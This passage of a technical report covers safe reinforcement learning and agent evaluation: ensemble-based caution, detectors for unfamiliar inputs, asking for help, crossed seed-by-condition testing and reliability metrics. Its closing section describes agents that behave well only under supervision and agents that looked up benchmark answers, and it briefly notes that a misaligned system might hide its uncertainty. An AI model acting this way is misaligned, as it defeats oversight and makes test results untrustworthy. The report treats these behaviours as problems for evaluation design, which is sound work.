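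The lowest score also only ranks the available plans, so if every plan is bad, the planner still picks the least bad one. Filos and colleagues therefore added a version that prompts the driver to take over when the models disagree too much about the chosen plan, as measured by the variance of their scores. The variance is about 14 for the scores 9, 9 and 1, and 0.2 for 6, 6 and 5. In 50 scenes that ended in a crash, the variance gave a useful warning four seconds earlier, but a single model's score did not. The system then learns from what the driver does. Its success rate rose with the number of these demonstrations, although the "driver" in the experiments was the simulator's autopilot.

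This trigger misses cases where all the models give the car's best plan a low score. Scores of 1, 1 and 1 have no variance, so the car would carry on without asking. A minimum acceptable score would fix this.

### Learning which action is cautious

In robust imitative planning, caution means driving as an expert plausibly would. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) studies systems that have no expert to copy and must learn on their own which action is cautious.

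In the first task, the system sees a handwritten digit and has eleven possible actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, which can be thought of as asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training on 60,000 digits, the system sees pictures of clothing. A person would probably choose the eleventh action, but a single network trained to predict rewards chose it less than 2% of the time.

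Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained 2,000 such networks. Their most cautious method repeatedly draws 20 of them, finds the one under which the current policy does worst, and improves the policy for that one. Suppose three networks predict that calling a boot a "7" will earn 0.9, 0.7 and 0. All three predict that asking for help will earn 0.25, because it always did. The average prediction for "7" is 0.53, which is higher than 0.25, but the worst is 0, so the method learns to ask for help without being told that this is the safe choice.

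The method asked for help on 89% of the clothing pictures when it considered each one separately, but on only 2% of the familiar digits. When it had to find one policy for all the clothing pictures together, it asked for help on 29% of them, because the network that is worst on average over 10,000 pictures may not be the worst for a particular one.

In a harder version, the stakes varied with the answer. Calling a picture a "9" earned 10 if correct and lost about 1.2 if wrong, while calling it a "0" earned 1 or lost about 0.2. Help was available only some of the time. The cautious policies often asked for help when it was available and otherwise shifted towards the low-stakes answers.

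The last task was a simple driving game. In training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road, and the agent lost points for hitting them. When obstacles later appeared on the road itself, ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed, while the cautious ones slowed down and hit fewer of them. Some of the networks predicted that hitting obstacles on the road would also lose points, and planning for the worst prediction was enough to make the policy careful.

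This kind of caution requires enough training data. In a version of the digit task with slightly noisy rewards, it disappeared when the networks trained on only 1% of the digits, because they had not learned that the reward for help was constant. The method also assumes that the system can predict what its actions will do and is uncertain only about their rewards. It could therefore help a robot that is uncertain whether its owner values a vase, but not a cart that can't predict how far it will slide.

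### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The methods so far treat disagreement between models as a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Other detectors compare the input with the training data directly, and what they can catch depends on why the input causes trouble. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads European traffic signs. The model may fail on a Chinese sign, which it was never meant to handle, on a rare European sign with few training images, or on a sign that was in the training data but that it never learned properly. Comparing inputs with the training data may catch the first two failures but not the third, because the badly learned sign will resemble the training data.

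*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested detectors on CoinRun, the game in which agents learn to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Whenever a detector raised an alarm, a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, chose the next action. Five of the detectors measured how uncertain the first agent was about its action. Two others looked for anomalies in the raw image or in the agent's internal representation of it.

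The agent did better with every detector than with no help. But asking for help at random, with a fixed chance at every step, clearly beat the five detectors based on action uncertainty and roughly tied with the two anomaly detectors. The agent was most often uncertain after it had already passed the coin, when it reached the far wall and the level did not end.

Trinh and colleagues tested how much better a detector could be by training two policies for when to ask on the test levels themselves, which a real builder could not do. The policy given the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's representation does not include the coin at all. That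 may be slightly too strong, since Langosco and colleagues' agents collected the coin somewhat more often than chance would predict. Still, a detector that depends on the agent's internal state will have difficulty detecting something the agent has learned to ignore.

Plaut describes a follow-up study by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the helper keeps control for the rest of the level. Two methods did best. One was again to ask for help with a fixed probability at each step, and the other was to ask when the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a threshold. With a 1% chance per step, the agent asks in 39% of levels that last 50 steps and 95% of those that last 300. Long levels are usually ones where the agent has missed the coin, so the fixed-probability method in effect asks for help after a long time without success. More elaborate detectors, including an ensemble,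 did no better than choosing levels at random. Plaut points out that relying on time works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. A cart could fall down the stairs before it asked for help.

Even a timely alarm may be of little use if it cannot distinguish dangerous novelty from harmless novelty. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that moves a box to a target. The trained policy succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. The researchers changed the box in five ways and counted a run as critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 cm.

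The three detectors did well on the usual measure, which is the chance that a step from a changed run looks more unusual than a step from an ordinary one. This chance averaged about 90%. Haider and colleagues then set a realistic alarm threshold and checked whether the alarm came early enough for the arm to prevent the fall by stopping. The table shows the results for the best detector, which predicts the next state and raises an alarm when the prediction is far off.

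| Change | Successful runs (of 100) | Critical runs (of 100) | Critical runs with an alarm in time | Other runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 56 | 36 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 29% | 100% |

With the sphere, an arm that stopped at every alarm would stop in about 92 of 100 runs and prevent a fall in about 29 of them. The other alarms correctly identified an unusual object, but the policy could handle it. A higher threshold would cause fewer needless stops but miss more falls. The detectors also had different strengths. One detector, which compared each state with those seen in training, was best when the box started near the edge and worst with the heavy box, whose weight shows only in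 how it moves.

The simplest signal of a language model's uncertainty is the probability it gives to its own answer. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers to which it gives a probability of 80% are right 80% of the time. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and found that models fine-tuned for chat are poorly calibrated. Even so, these models tended to give higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. Developers therefore can't treat this probability as the chance that the answer is right, but they can use it to choose which questions to pass to a person. The signal may be weaker in the long tasks that agents now carry out, because these are much more complex than multiple-choice questions.

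### A guarantee for learners that ask

Most theories of learning by trial and error assume that the learner can recover from any mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, dropped that assumption. At each step t, their learner sees an input x_t and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action. The payoff μ_t is the chance that the action avoids a catastrophe at that step, if none has happened yet. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of the payoffs, and its regret is the mentor's product minus its own:

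regret = Π μ_t(x_t, mentor's action) − Π μ_t(x_t, learner's action)

A learner with a 99.9% chance of being safe at each step has only a 5% chance of staying safe for 3,000 steps, because the probabilities multiply. A low average rate of mistakes is therefore not enough, and the total risk over all steps has to shrink towards zero.

The first theorem shows that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner that asks the mentor in an ever smaller share of steps has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In that worst case, the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe and the mentor never does. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, and the safe action in each section is independent of the safe actions in the others. A learner that rarely asks has to guess in most sections.

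The second theorem is positive. It states that the regret and the share of steps spent asking both approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows, under three assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and answers every time the learner asks.
- What is safe for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. Formally, if the learner at x copies the mentor's action for x′, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L‖x − x′‖, where L is a constant.
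- The learner knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every combination of two actions. If only this is finite, the inputs must also be random enough not to concentrate in a tiny region. Under a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, an adversary may choose them.

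The learner mostly follows a standard algorithm that gives more weight to policies that have agreed with the mentor. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the learner is about to take.

The assumption about similar inputs can fail near a sharp boundary. Suppose the mentor drives the cart at full speed until exactly 1 m from the stairwell and then brakes. "Keep going" is right at 1.01 m but fatal at 0.99 m, so no constant L satisfies the assumption. If the mentor brakes at 1.5 m instead, a learner that copies "keep going" from a slightly greater distance uses up only part of the spare half metre. A cautious mentor is therefore easier to learn from safely. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so a learner may take risks if its mentor does.

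The proven bound on the share of steps spent asking for help can fall extremely slowly. If each input consists of n numbers within fixed limits, the bound over T steps falls roughly as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring slowly growing terms. Halving it takes 64 times as many steps when n is 1, and more than four trillion times as many when n is 10. A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so the bound would fall far more slowly still. Plaut sees the theorem as support for the general strategy of following an ordinary method and asking for help when a situation is unfamiliar, and does not propose the algorithm for practical use.

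### Telling language-model agents that they may quit

An agent that handles someone's email or bank account often works from incomplete instructions with nobody present. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether such agents become safer if their instructions allow them to abandon the task.

The study tested 12 language models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, including bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The user's request was always harmless but left out something important, and the simulator made trouble more likely. One of the 12 models, Qwen3-32B, also simulated the tools and graded every run, including its own, from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Each model did the tasks under three sets of instructions: the standard ones, the same with a sentence saying that it could quit at any time, and a version that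 ordered it to quit in four situations. It had to quit when it could not rule out harm from any available action, when it needed to know more about the task, when it needed to know more about the situation, and when it knew too little to judge the consequences. The order did not apply if a safe action or a safe way to find out more was available.

Allowing the models to quit raised safety by 0.17 on average and hardly affected helpfulness. Ordering them to quit in the four situations raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

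One example shows why permission may not be enough. A user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Under the standard instructions, the agent assumes the first is correct. With permission to quit, it recognises the ambiguity but has no reason to treat the choice of address as unsettled, so it sends the money anyway. Under the order to quit, it stops and asks the user which address to use.

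The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Tasks quit when ordered to | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | +0.29 | +0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Across the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. Across the six open models, which mostly did not follow the instruction, safety rose by about 0.15 and helpfulness rose by 0.04. The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 across all twelve models therefore understates the loss for the models that responded most to the instruction.

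The test also favours quitting, because every task contained a trap and an agent that quits before doing anything risky gets full marks for safety. In ordinary work most requests are probably clear enough, and an agent that abandoned many of them would be much less useful. Plaut also acknowledges that the study did not test instructions that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so some of the gain may come from the general emphasis on safety. Even if it does, the change requires a developer to add only a paragraph of text.

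### Shared errors, unsafe fallbacks and late help

An ensemble warns of a danger only if at least one member detects it. Suppose five models each miss a danger 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. If half of each model's mistakes come from a shared cause, such as the same gap in the training data, all five miss it at least 5% of the time. Shared causes are common among models from one pipeline. The CoinRun agents ran past the coin when trained with several different seeds, and three copies of a cart that steers toward the green lamp would give the same high score to a plan that follows the lamp to a blank wall. Deliberately training models to differ, as DivDis does, should help more than adding copies.

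The models can also share an error about the fallback action, which the system takes to stay safe when it is uncertain. In the digit experiment, every network predicted that asking for help would earn 0.25 for a picture of clothing, although none had seen an example of this. They agreed because the reward for asking had never varied. If asking for help had been harmful in the new setting, the ensemble would have recommended it just as confidently.

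Stopping, the usual fallback, isn't always safe. A car that stops on a motorway because it cannot identify something ahead may be hit from behind. Haider and colleagues measured how often stopping would have worked for their robot arm by replaying each critical run and stopping the arm earlier and earlier until the box no longer fell. Stopping in time could have prevented 124 of the 130 critical runs with the four kinds of stationary object, but only 27 of the 68 with the moving box, so even a perfect detector would not have prevented most of those falls. A system that can't rely on stopping needs a fallback suited to the situation, such as pulling over at the next exit for a car, and the builder has to test that behaviour like any other.

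If a safe fallback exists, a system can learn without a mentor. Plaut describes work with Liaw (2026) on a learner that either follows its trained policy, which may earn or lose a great deal, or takes a fallback that always earns zero. The learner tries its policy only in situations close to familiar ones and gradually learns where the policy works. The proof assumes that rewards change gradually as situations become less familiar and that each situation is independent of the last. The second assumption does not hold for a cart, whose next position depends on its present one.

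Help can also arrive too late. If a supervisor takes five seconds to answer, a cart moving at 2 m/s travels 10 m in the meantime. The cart has to stop before it asks, so asking for help usually also requires a safe fallback. The warning in Filos and colleagues' work came four seconds before the crash. A car travelling at 30 m/s on a motorway would cover 120 m in that time, and a driver who was not watching the road would need part of it to understand the warning.

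Supervisors have limited time too. If 100 carts each ask for help twice an hour and every answer takes a minute, they create 200 minutes of work an hour, which requires four people. A detector as sensitive as those in the robot-arm test would create much more work.

The helper also has to know what to do. In CoinRun the helper had trained on the test levels, and in the driving experiments it was an autopilot that could already handle the roads. A situation that is unfamiliar to the system may be just as unfamiliar to a human supervisor.

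Finally, the system has to be willing to ask for help. Plaut accepts that a system with the wrong goals might hide its uncertainty, and does not propose asking for help as a way to detect such a system after deployment. The aim is to train systems to remain uncertain about what people want from them, so that asking is the best way to find out.

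## Testing for all three at once

An engineer could test the warehouse cart for each requirement separately by running one trained copy on wet floors and in other changed conditions, comparing ten copies in the training building, and counting how often one copy falls in ordinary use. The pipeline could pass all three tests and still produce carts that fall down the stairs. For example, comparing copies on dry floors would not reveal one that brakes too late for a wet floor. If one copy in ten brakes that late, an engineer who tests a single copy on wet floors has a 10% chance of picking one that does.

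### Every copy in every condition

In a crossed design, the engineer trains several copies with different seeds and runs each copy in the same set of conditions, recording the return and any constraint violations. Each pairing of a copy with a condition is a cell, so 10 copies and 5 conditions make 50 cells. With 200 episodes (complete runs) per cell, there are 10,000 episodes in total.

Suppose copy 7 falls in 5% of its wet-floor episodes, and nothing else goes wrong. The falls would be distributed like this:

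| | Dry floor | Dim light | Lower camera | Wet floor | New starting places | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 7 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 10 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 10 of 1,000 |
| Other nine copies | 0 of 1,800 | 0 of 1,800 | 0 of 1,800 | 0 of 1,800 | 0 of 1,800 | 0 of 9,000 |
| All copies | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 10 of 2,000 | 0 of 2,000 | 10 of 10,000 |

The pooled fall rate is only 0.1%, but a customer who receives copy 7 and has a wet floor will see a fall in one run out of 20. The average return makes the problem even harder to see. If a normal run earns 60 and a fall earns nothing, the average over all 10,000 episodes is 59.94.

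The violation rate of copy i in condition j can be written as

p_ij = p + a_i + b_j + e_ij

where p is the overall rate, a_i is how far copy i's average lies above it, b_j is the same for condition j, and e_ij is whatever remains. Here p is 0.1%, copy 7's average is 1% and the wet-floor average is 0.5%. If the effects of copy and condition simply added up, the rate for copy 7 on a wet floor would be 0.1 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.4%. It is actually 5%, so e_ij is 3.6 percentage points. Statisticians call this remainder an interaction. An engineer can estimate it only by testing copies and conditions in combination.

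The pattern is very unlikely to be chance. If each of the ten falls were equally likely to occur in any of the 50 cells, the probability of all ten occurring in the same cell would be 1 in 50⁹, or less than one in a million billion.

### What a clean result proves

A cell without violations may still be dangerous. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate, which is roughly 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 200 clean episodes, the limit is about 1.5%.

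If all 10,000 episodes are clean, the same rule limits the average rate over the grid to 0.03%. It does not limit the rate in each cell to 0.03%, because one cell with a rate of 1.5% would by itself produce an average of 0.03%.

Strict limits take many episodes to verify. To show that falls occur in no more than 1 in 10,000 runs in each cell, the engineer needs about 30,000 episodes per cell without a fall, or 1.5 million for the grid. It may be possible to run that many in a simulator, but a real cart making 200 runs a day would need about 20 years.

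More episodes also can't make up for too few copies. If ten copies are all safe, up to 26% of the copies that the pipeline produces could still be unsafe at the same level of confidence. With five safe copies, the figure is 45%. To bring it down to 5%, the engineer needs 59 safe copies. These figures hold only if 200 episodes are enough to recognise an unsafe copy. A copy that falls in 0.5% of wet-floor runs has a 37% chance of not falling in its 200 episodes.

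The engineer chooses the test conditions. No calculation can therefore extend the result to an untested condition, unless the engineer picked the tested ones at random from a wider set.

### What to report

A useful report of a crossed test includes the mean return and violation rate in each condition, the spread across copies within each condition, the worst cell, and the number of episodes behind each figure. The worst of 50 results is partly bad luck. If every cell had a true violation rate of 0.5%, the average cell would have one violation in 200 episodes, but the worst would most likely have four. The engineer should therefore run the worst cell again with fresh episodes before estimating its rate. Even ten violations in 200 episodes are compatible with true rates from about 2.4% to 9%.

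Some common summary statistics would leave out copy 7. The interquartile mean, for example, discards the highest and lowest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With ten copies, it would discard the only one that falls and give a violation rate of zero.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains ten copies for each method and tests each copy in 1,000 episodes. An episode counts as safe only if every state satisfies every constraint. The paper reports the interquartile mean but adds three figures that can reveal a bad copy: the share of safe episodes among all 10,000, the largest single violation, and the safety rate of the worst copy. In the cart example, the worst copy's safety rate would be 99%, because copy 7 falls in 10 of its 1,000 episodes. That rate is an average over five conditions, so the engineer would still need the individual cells to find the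 5% failure rate.

### Tests that combine shift and safety

Existing tests cover different parts of this grid. *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests distribution shift and constraint violations in separate small worlds. In the lava world, the bridge moves by one square after training. An agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, with a limit of 100 steps. After a million training steps, two standard learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the changed world. Some agents ran straight at the lava, while others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. An agent stuck against a wall scores −100 but does no damage, so the average return does not show how often the agents entered the lava.

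In another of the worlds, a robot that is not waterproof has to reach a goal on an island without touching the water, even while it is learning. The agent receives its distance from the water as extra information. Rainbow and A2C both learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times because neither had a way to treat the distance as a limit. The island stays the same throughout, so the test measures safety without distribution shift.

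The researchers trained each agent with 20 seeds and then dropped the worst quarter of the runs, because A2C was sometimes unstable. Dropping those runs makes sense when comparing what the algorithms can achieve, but it removes the most important data for testing underspecification, since a customer might receive an agent from one of the dropped runs.

The real-world reinforcement learning suite combines distribution shift and safety in the same task by adding physical changes and safety constraints to standard simulated control tasks. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), for instance, uses the suite's limits on a walking humanoid's joint positions, a simpler walker's joint speeds and the position of a cart that balances a pole.

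Mankowitz and colleagues ran their experiments on combined worst cases in this suite. They first trained policies that met their constraints in the original simulation, then altered the simulation further and further. The return fell and the cost rose above its limit, so meeting a constraint in training was no guarantee of meeting it elsewhere. They measured the excess cost as

max(0, average cost − limit)

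This formula works best when the evaluator applies it to each copy before averaging. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and two copies have costs of 0.05 and 0.15. Their average cost is 0.1, so averaging first would give an excess of 0 and hide the second copy's violation. Applying the formula first gives excesses of 0 and 0.05, which average to 0.025.

Mankowitz and colleagues also combined return and cost in one score, subtracting 1,000 times the excess cost from the return. With a limit of 0.1, a policy that incurs twice the permitted cost loses 100 points, which it can recover by raising its return by 100. An engineer who regards the limit as binding needs to see return and cost separately. The experiments used five seeds, and the main results average over seeds, tasks and altered simulations, so they do not show which combination performed worst.

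*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks, along with ways to disturb what an agent observes, the action it carries out, or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random or chosen by an adversary. In one version, the adversary is a language model that receives the current state and reward and gives the agent a false state. This adversary reduced a standard agent's performance more than random noise from the same range did.

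For safety, Gu and colleagues tested two algorithms, CRPO and PCRPO, on a simulated two-legged walker, adding random noise either to its actions or to the cost signal from which it learned its limits. CRPO quickly got worse, while PCRPO did better with the noise than without it. But the noise was present during both training and testing, so the experiment measures learning in noisy conditions, not the effect of a shift. In a separate experiment without safety constraints, standard agents lost more performance when the noise began only after training.

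*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer library that tests 17 algorithms in 273 altered configurations. The alterations include changes to physics, observations and the appearance of objects, and delays between observation and action. In tasks with a cost limit, the limit still applies after the environment changes, so the library can test safety and distribution shift together. It includes two methods designed to keep cost low when the dynamics change.

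The robust algorithms did better on average than the standard ones, but both did much worse as the shifts became more severe. The kind of shift an algorithm was designed for did not reliably predict which shifts it would handle well. An engineer therefore can't choose a method for wet floors from its description without testing it.

The diabetes experiments by Kwon and colleagues also test for violations under distribution shift, in 72 combinations of algorithm, type of diabetes and age group. This design can show that an algorithm works for adults but fails for children. Measuring how much copies of the same algorithm differ requires comparing seeds within each setting, not just comparing algorithms.

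### Judging a method over many versions of a task

Researchers can also draw the wrong conclusion about a training method by testing it on only one version of a task. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues studied this with traffic lights in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). "Control the lights at an intersection" describes many different tasks, because intersections differ in their lanes, turns and traffic. They call a task described this loosely "underspecified", but this report uses the word differently when discussing training pipelines.

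They compared six control methods on 164 intersections in Salt Lake City, four of which used deep reinforcement learning. The score was the average delay per vehicle relative to a simple timetable that nobody had tuned, so lower was better. A method's overall score was

E = Σ s_i p_i

where s_i is its score at intersection i and p_i is how common that kind of intersection is.

On the single intersection used in earlier research, a method called IPPO looked good, scoring 0.84 (lower is better). Over the whole family of intersections it scored 1.7, the worst of the six methods and worse than the untuned timetable. The two methods that did not use reinforcement learning, one of them a tuned timetable, beat all four that did. Jayawardana and colleagues caution that this is evidence against testing on one intersection, not against using reinforcement learning for traffic lights. They found similar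 problems in standard control tasks. Four methods all got a perfect score on the usual version of a task in which a cart balances a pole, but they did not over 576 versions of it.

The study tests whether a training method works on more than the example chosen to demonstrate it. It does not test whether one policy handles a change, because each intersection had its own trained model. If the engineer trained all ten copies in one convenient building, a crossed test of the cart's pipeline might not show whether the pipeline also works when the training is done in other buildings.

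Training 164 models for each method takes a lot of compute, so Jayawardana and colleagues looked for ways to estimate the results with fewer models. The best approach grouped similar intersections, tested one from each group and weighted its score by how common the group was. The estimates were reasonably accurate with half as many models. This works for an average, but an unusual intersection can be grouped with ordinary ones and go untested. An engineer looking for violations should therefore add the conditions that seem most dangerous, even if they are rare.

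### Twelve measures of a language-model agent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability for language-model agents. The measures fall into four groups and draw on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Each ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
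| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take the actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Environment | The same ratio when data formats or tool names change |
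| | Wording | The same ratio when the instructions are paraphrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success gets higher confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a broken rule |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the violations |

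Outcome consistency is

C = (1/T) Σ (2p̂_t − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and p̂_t is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Five runs can't split evenly, so an agent whose success on every task was a coin toss would score about 0.2 on average, not 0.

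The original formula for this measure overstated the variation between runs by a factor of 5/4, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Every task with mixed results then got a negative score, which the program set to zero. A task that succeeded in four of five runs therefore scored the same as one that succeeded in three.

The safety score is

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm)

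which is 1 minus the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. A violation has a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high, and each task counts only its worst violation.

Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but excludes safety. They explain that serious violations are rare, so an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They treat safety as a constraint, so high scores on the other three cannot make up for violations.

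The data support leaving safety out of the overall score. The agent with the worst safety record broke a rule in 33% of its tasks, yet its safety score was 0.77. It scored 0.72 for consistency, 0.43 for predictability and 0.92 for robustness, an average of 0.69. Including safety as a fourth group would have raised its overall score to 0.71.

Like an expected-cost limit, though, the safety score can be the same for rare severe violations and more frequent minor ones. An agent that causes a severe violation in 1% of tasks and one that causes a minor violation in 4% both score 0.99. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent should also look at the number of severe violations.

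### What the measures found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two tests, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA is a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent deals with airline customers. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. The table shows the scores of four of the 15 models across both tests.

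| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Wording | Discrimination | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Least consistent in outcome | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

The most accurate agent had a discrimination score of 0.54, where guessing would score 0.5. Its confidence is therefore almost useless for identifying its wrong answers, so the agent would be poor at judging when to ask for help. The least accurate agent was fairly consistent, but mainly because it failed most tasks every time.

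Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Over the two years, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The reliability scale somewhat exaggerates the difference in improvement, because an agent that completed only a sixth of its tasks already scored 0.69, which left limited room to improve. The lack of progress between successive models on GAIA is better evidence, since it does not depend on comparing two scales.

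Calibration improved noticeably. Most agents handled faults in their tools well, but many still had trouble with paraphrased instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

The newest models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low or moderate in severity, but in the published scores, nine of the 15 agents had an average severity weight above 0.5, the value for a medium violation. GPT-4o, another language model, judged the violations, so its mistakes affect these figures too.

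The sample is small for a safety test. If an agent broke no rule in five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks (130 runs), the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2.3% on its violation rate for those tasks. The bound for airline tasks in general is about 11%, because it depends on the number of tasks rather than the number of runs.

The study measures robustness and safety separately. Its robustness scores compare accuracy under altered and normal conditions, and none of its twelve formulas gives a violation rate for each altered condition. An agent could stay accurate after a change in data format but start skipping identity checks. An evaluator who keeps the full records can check for this by calculating compliance separately for each condition.

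The five repeated runs also don't measure underspecification, because they all use one finished model. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, so the remaining differences between runs come from sources such as rounding errors that vary with server load.

### Testing without retraining

Outsiders can rarely afford to train a large model even once, so they have only one row of the grid. That row is enough to assess the copy people will use, as long as the developer does not change it. After an update, the evaluator has to repeat the test, because the new version may behave differently in situations where the training data left the behavior open.

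With a single copy, the evaluator can divide all the test episodes among conditions. Suppose one condition in 100 is dangerous, and the system breaks a rule in 20% of its episodes there. With 10,000 episodes, an evaluator who draws 50 conditions at random and runs 200 episodes in each has a 39% chance of finding a dangerous one. Drawing 500 conditions and running 20 episodes in each raises the chance to 99%. The broader test is worse at detecting rare violations, since 20 episodes will usually show none if the system breaks the rule only 1% of the time. A sensible compromise is to test many conditions briefly and then run many more episodes in the ones that look suspicious.

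If the developer has released the model's weights, outsiders can also fine-tune several copies with different seeds, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. D'Amour and colleagues did this with the BiT image classifiers. But fine-tuned copies share all their earlier training, so they probably understate how much separately trained models would vary. Chang and colleagues found that language models' refusals were more alike when the copies shared a pretraining seed.

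Developers could fill part of the gap by training several small versions of a model with different seeds and publishing the violation rate of each copy in each condition. This would show which behaviours the training does not determine at that size. The spread might differ at full size, so outsiders could use the results to decide what to test, but they would still need to test the full model.

### When the system can recognise a test

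All these statistics depend on the system behaving the same way in tests as in use. If it can tell the two apart, the test itself introduces a distribution shift.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* has a simple version of this problem. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut to the goal when the supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, although the designer wants it to avoid the shortcut in both cases. Rainbow and A2C learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. An engineer who tested them only under supervision would find no violations, however many episodes the test included. The researchers compare this behavior to that of diesel cars that ran differently when they detected an emissions test.

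Those agents received a clear signal and had practised in both situations. A language model has to pick up less obvious clues, but evaluators sometimes supply them by accident. Researchers at Princeton University found that some GAIA tasks gave the agent files whose location included the benchmark's name. The task's folder also contained the correct answer. In many other cases, agents looked up the answers directly on websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The researchers removed the name and the answers from the files and blocked common websites of this kind. An agent that looks up an answer will probably find it every time, so this kind of leak can inflate consistency as well as accuracy.

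Recognition also weakens the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its test episodes and behaves perfectly in them, but breaks rules at rate q in the others and in real use. The test will then show a violation rate of

(1 − r)q

If the true rate q is 5% and the model recognises 80% of episodes as tests (r), the measured rate is 1%. A clean result in 200 episodes then gives only as much evidence as 40 unrecognised episodes, and the upper limit on the true rate rises from 1.5% to about 7%. If the model recognises every episode, a clean result sets no upper limit.

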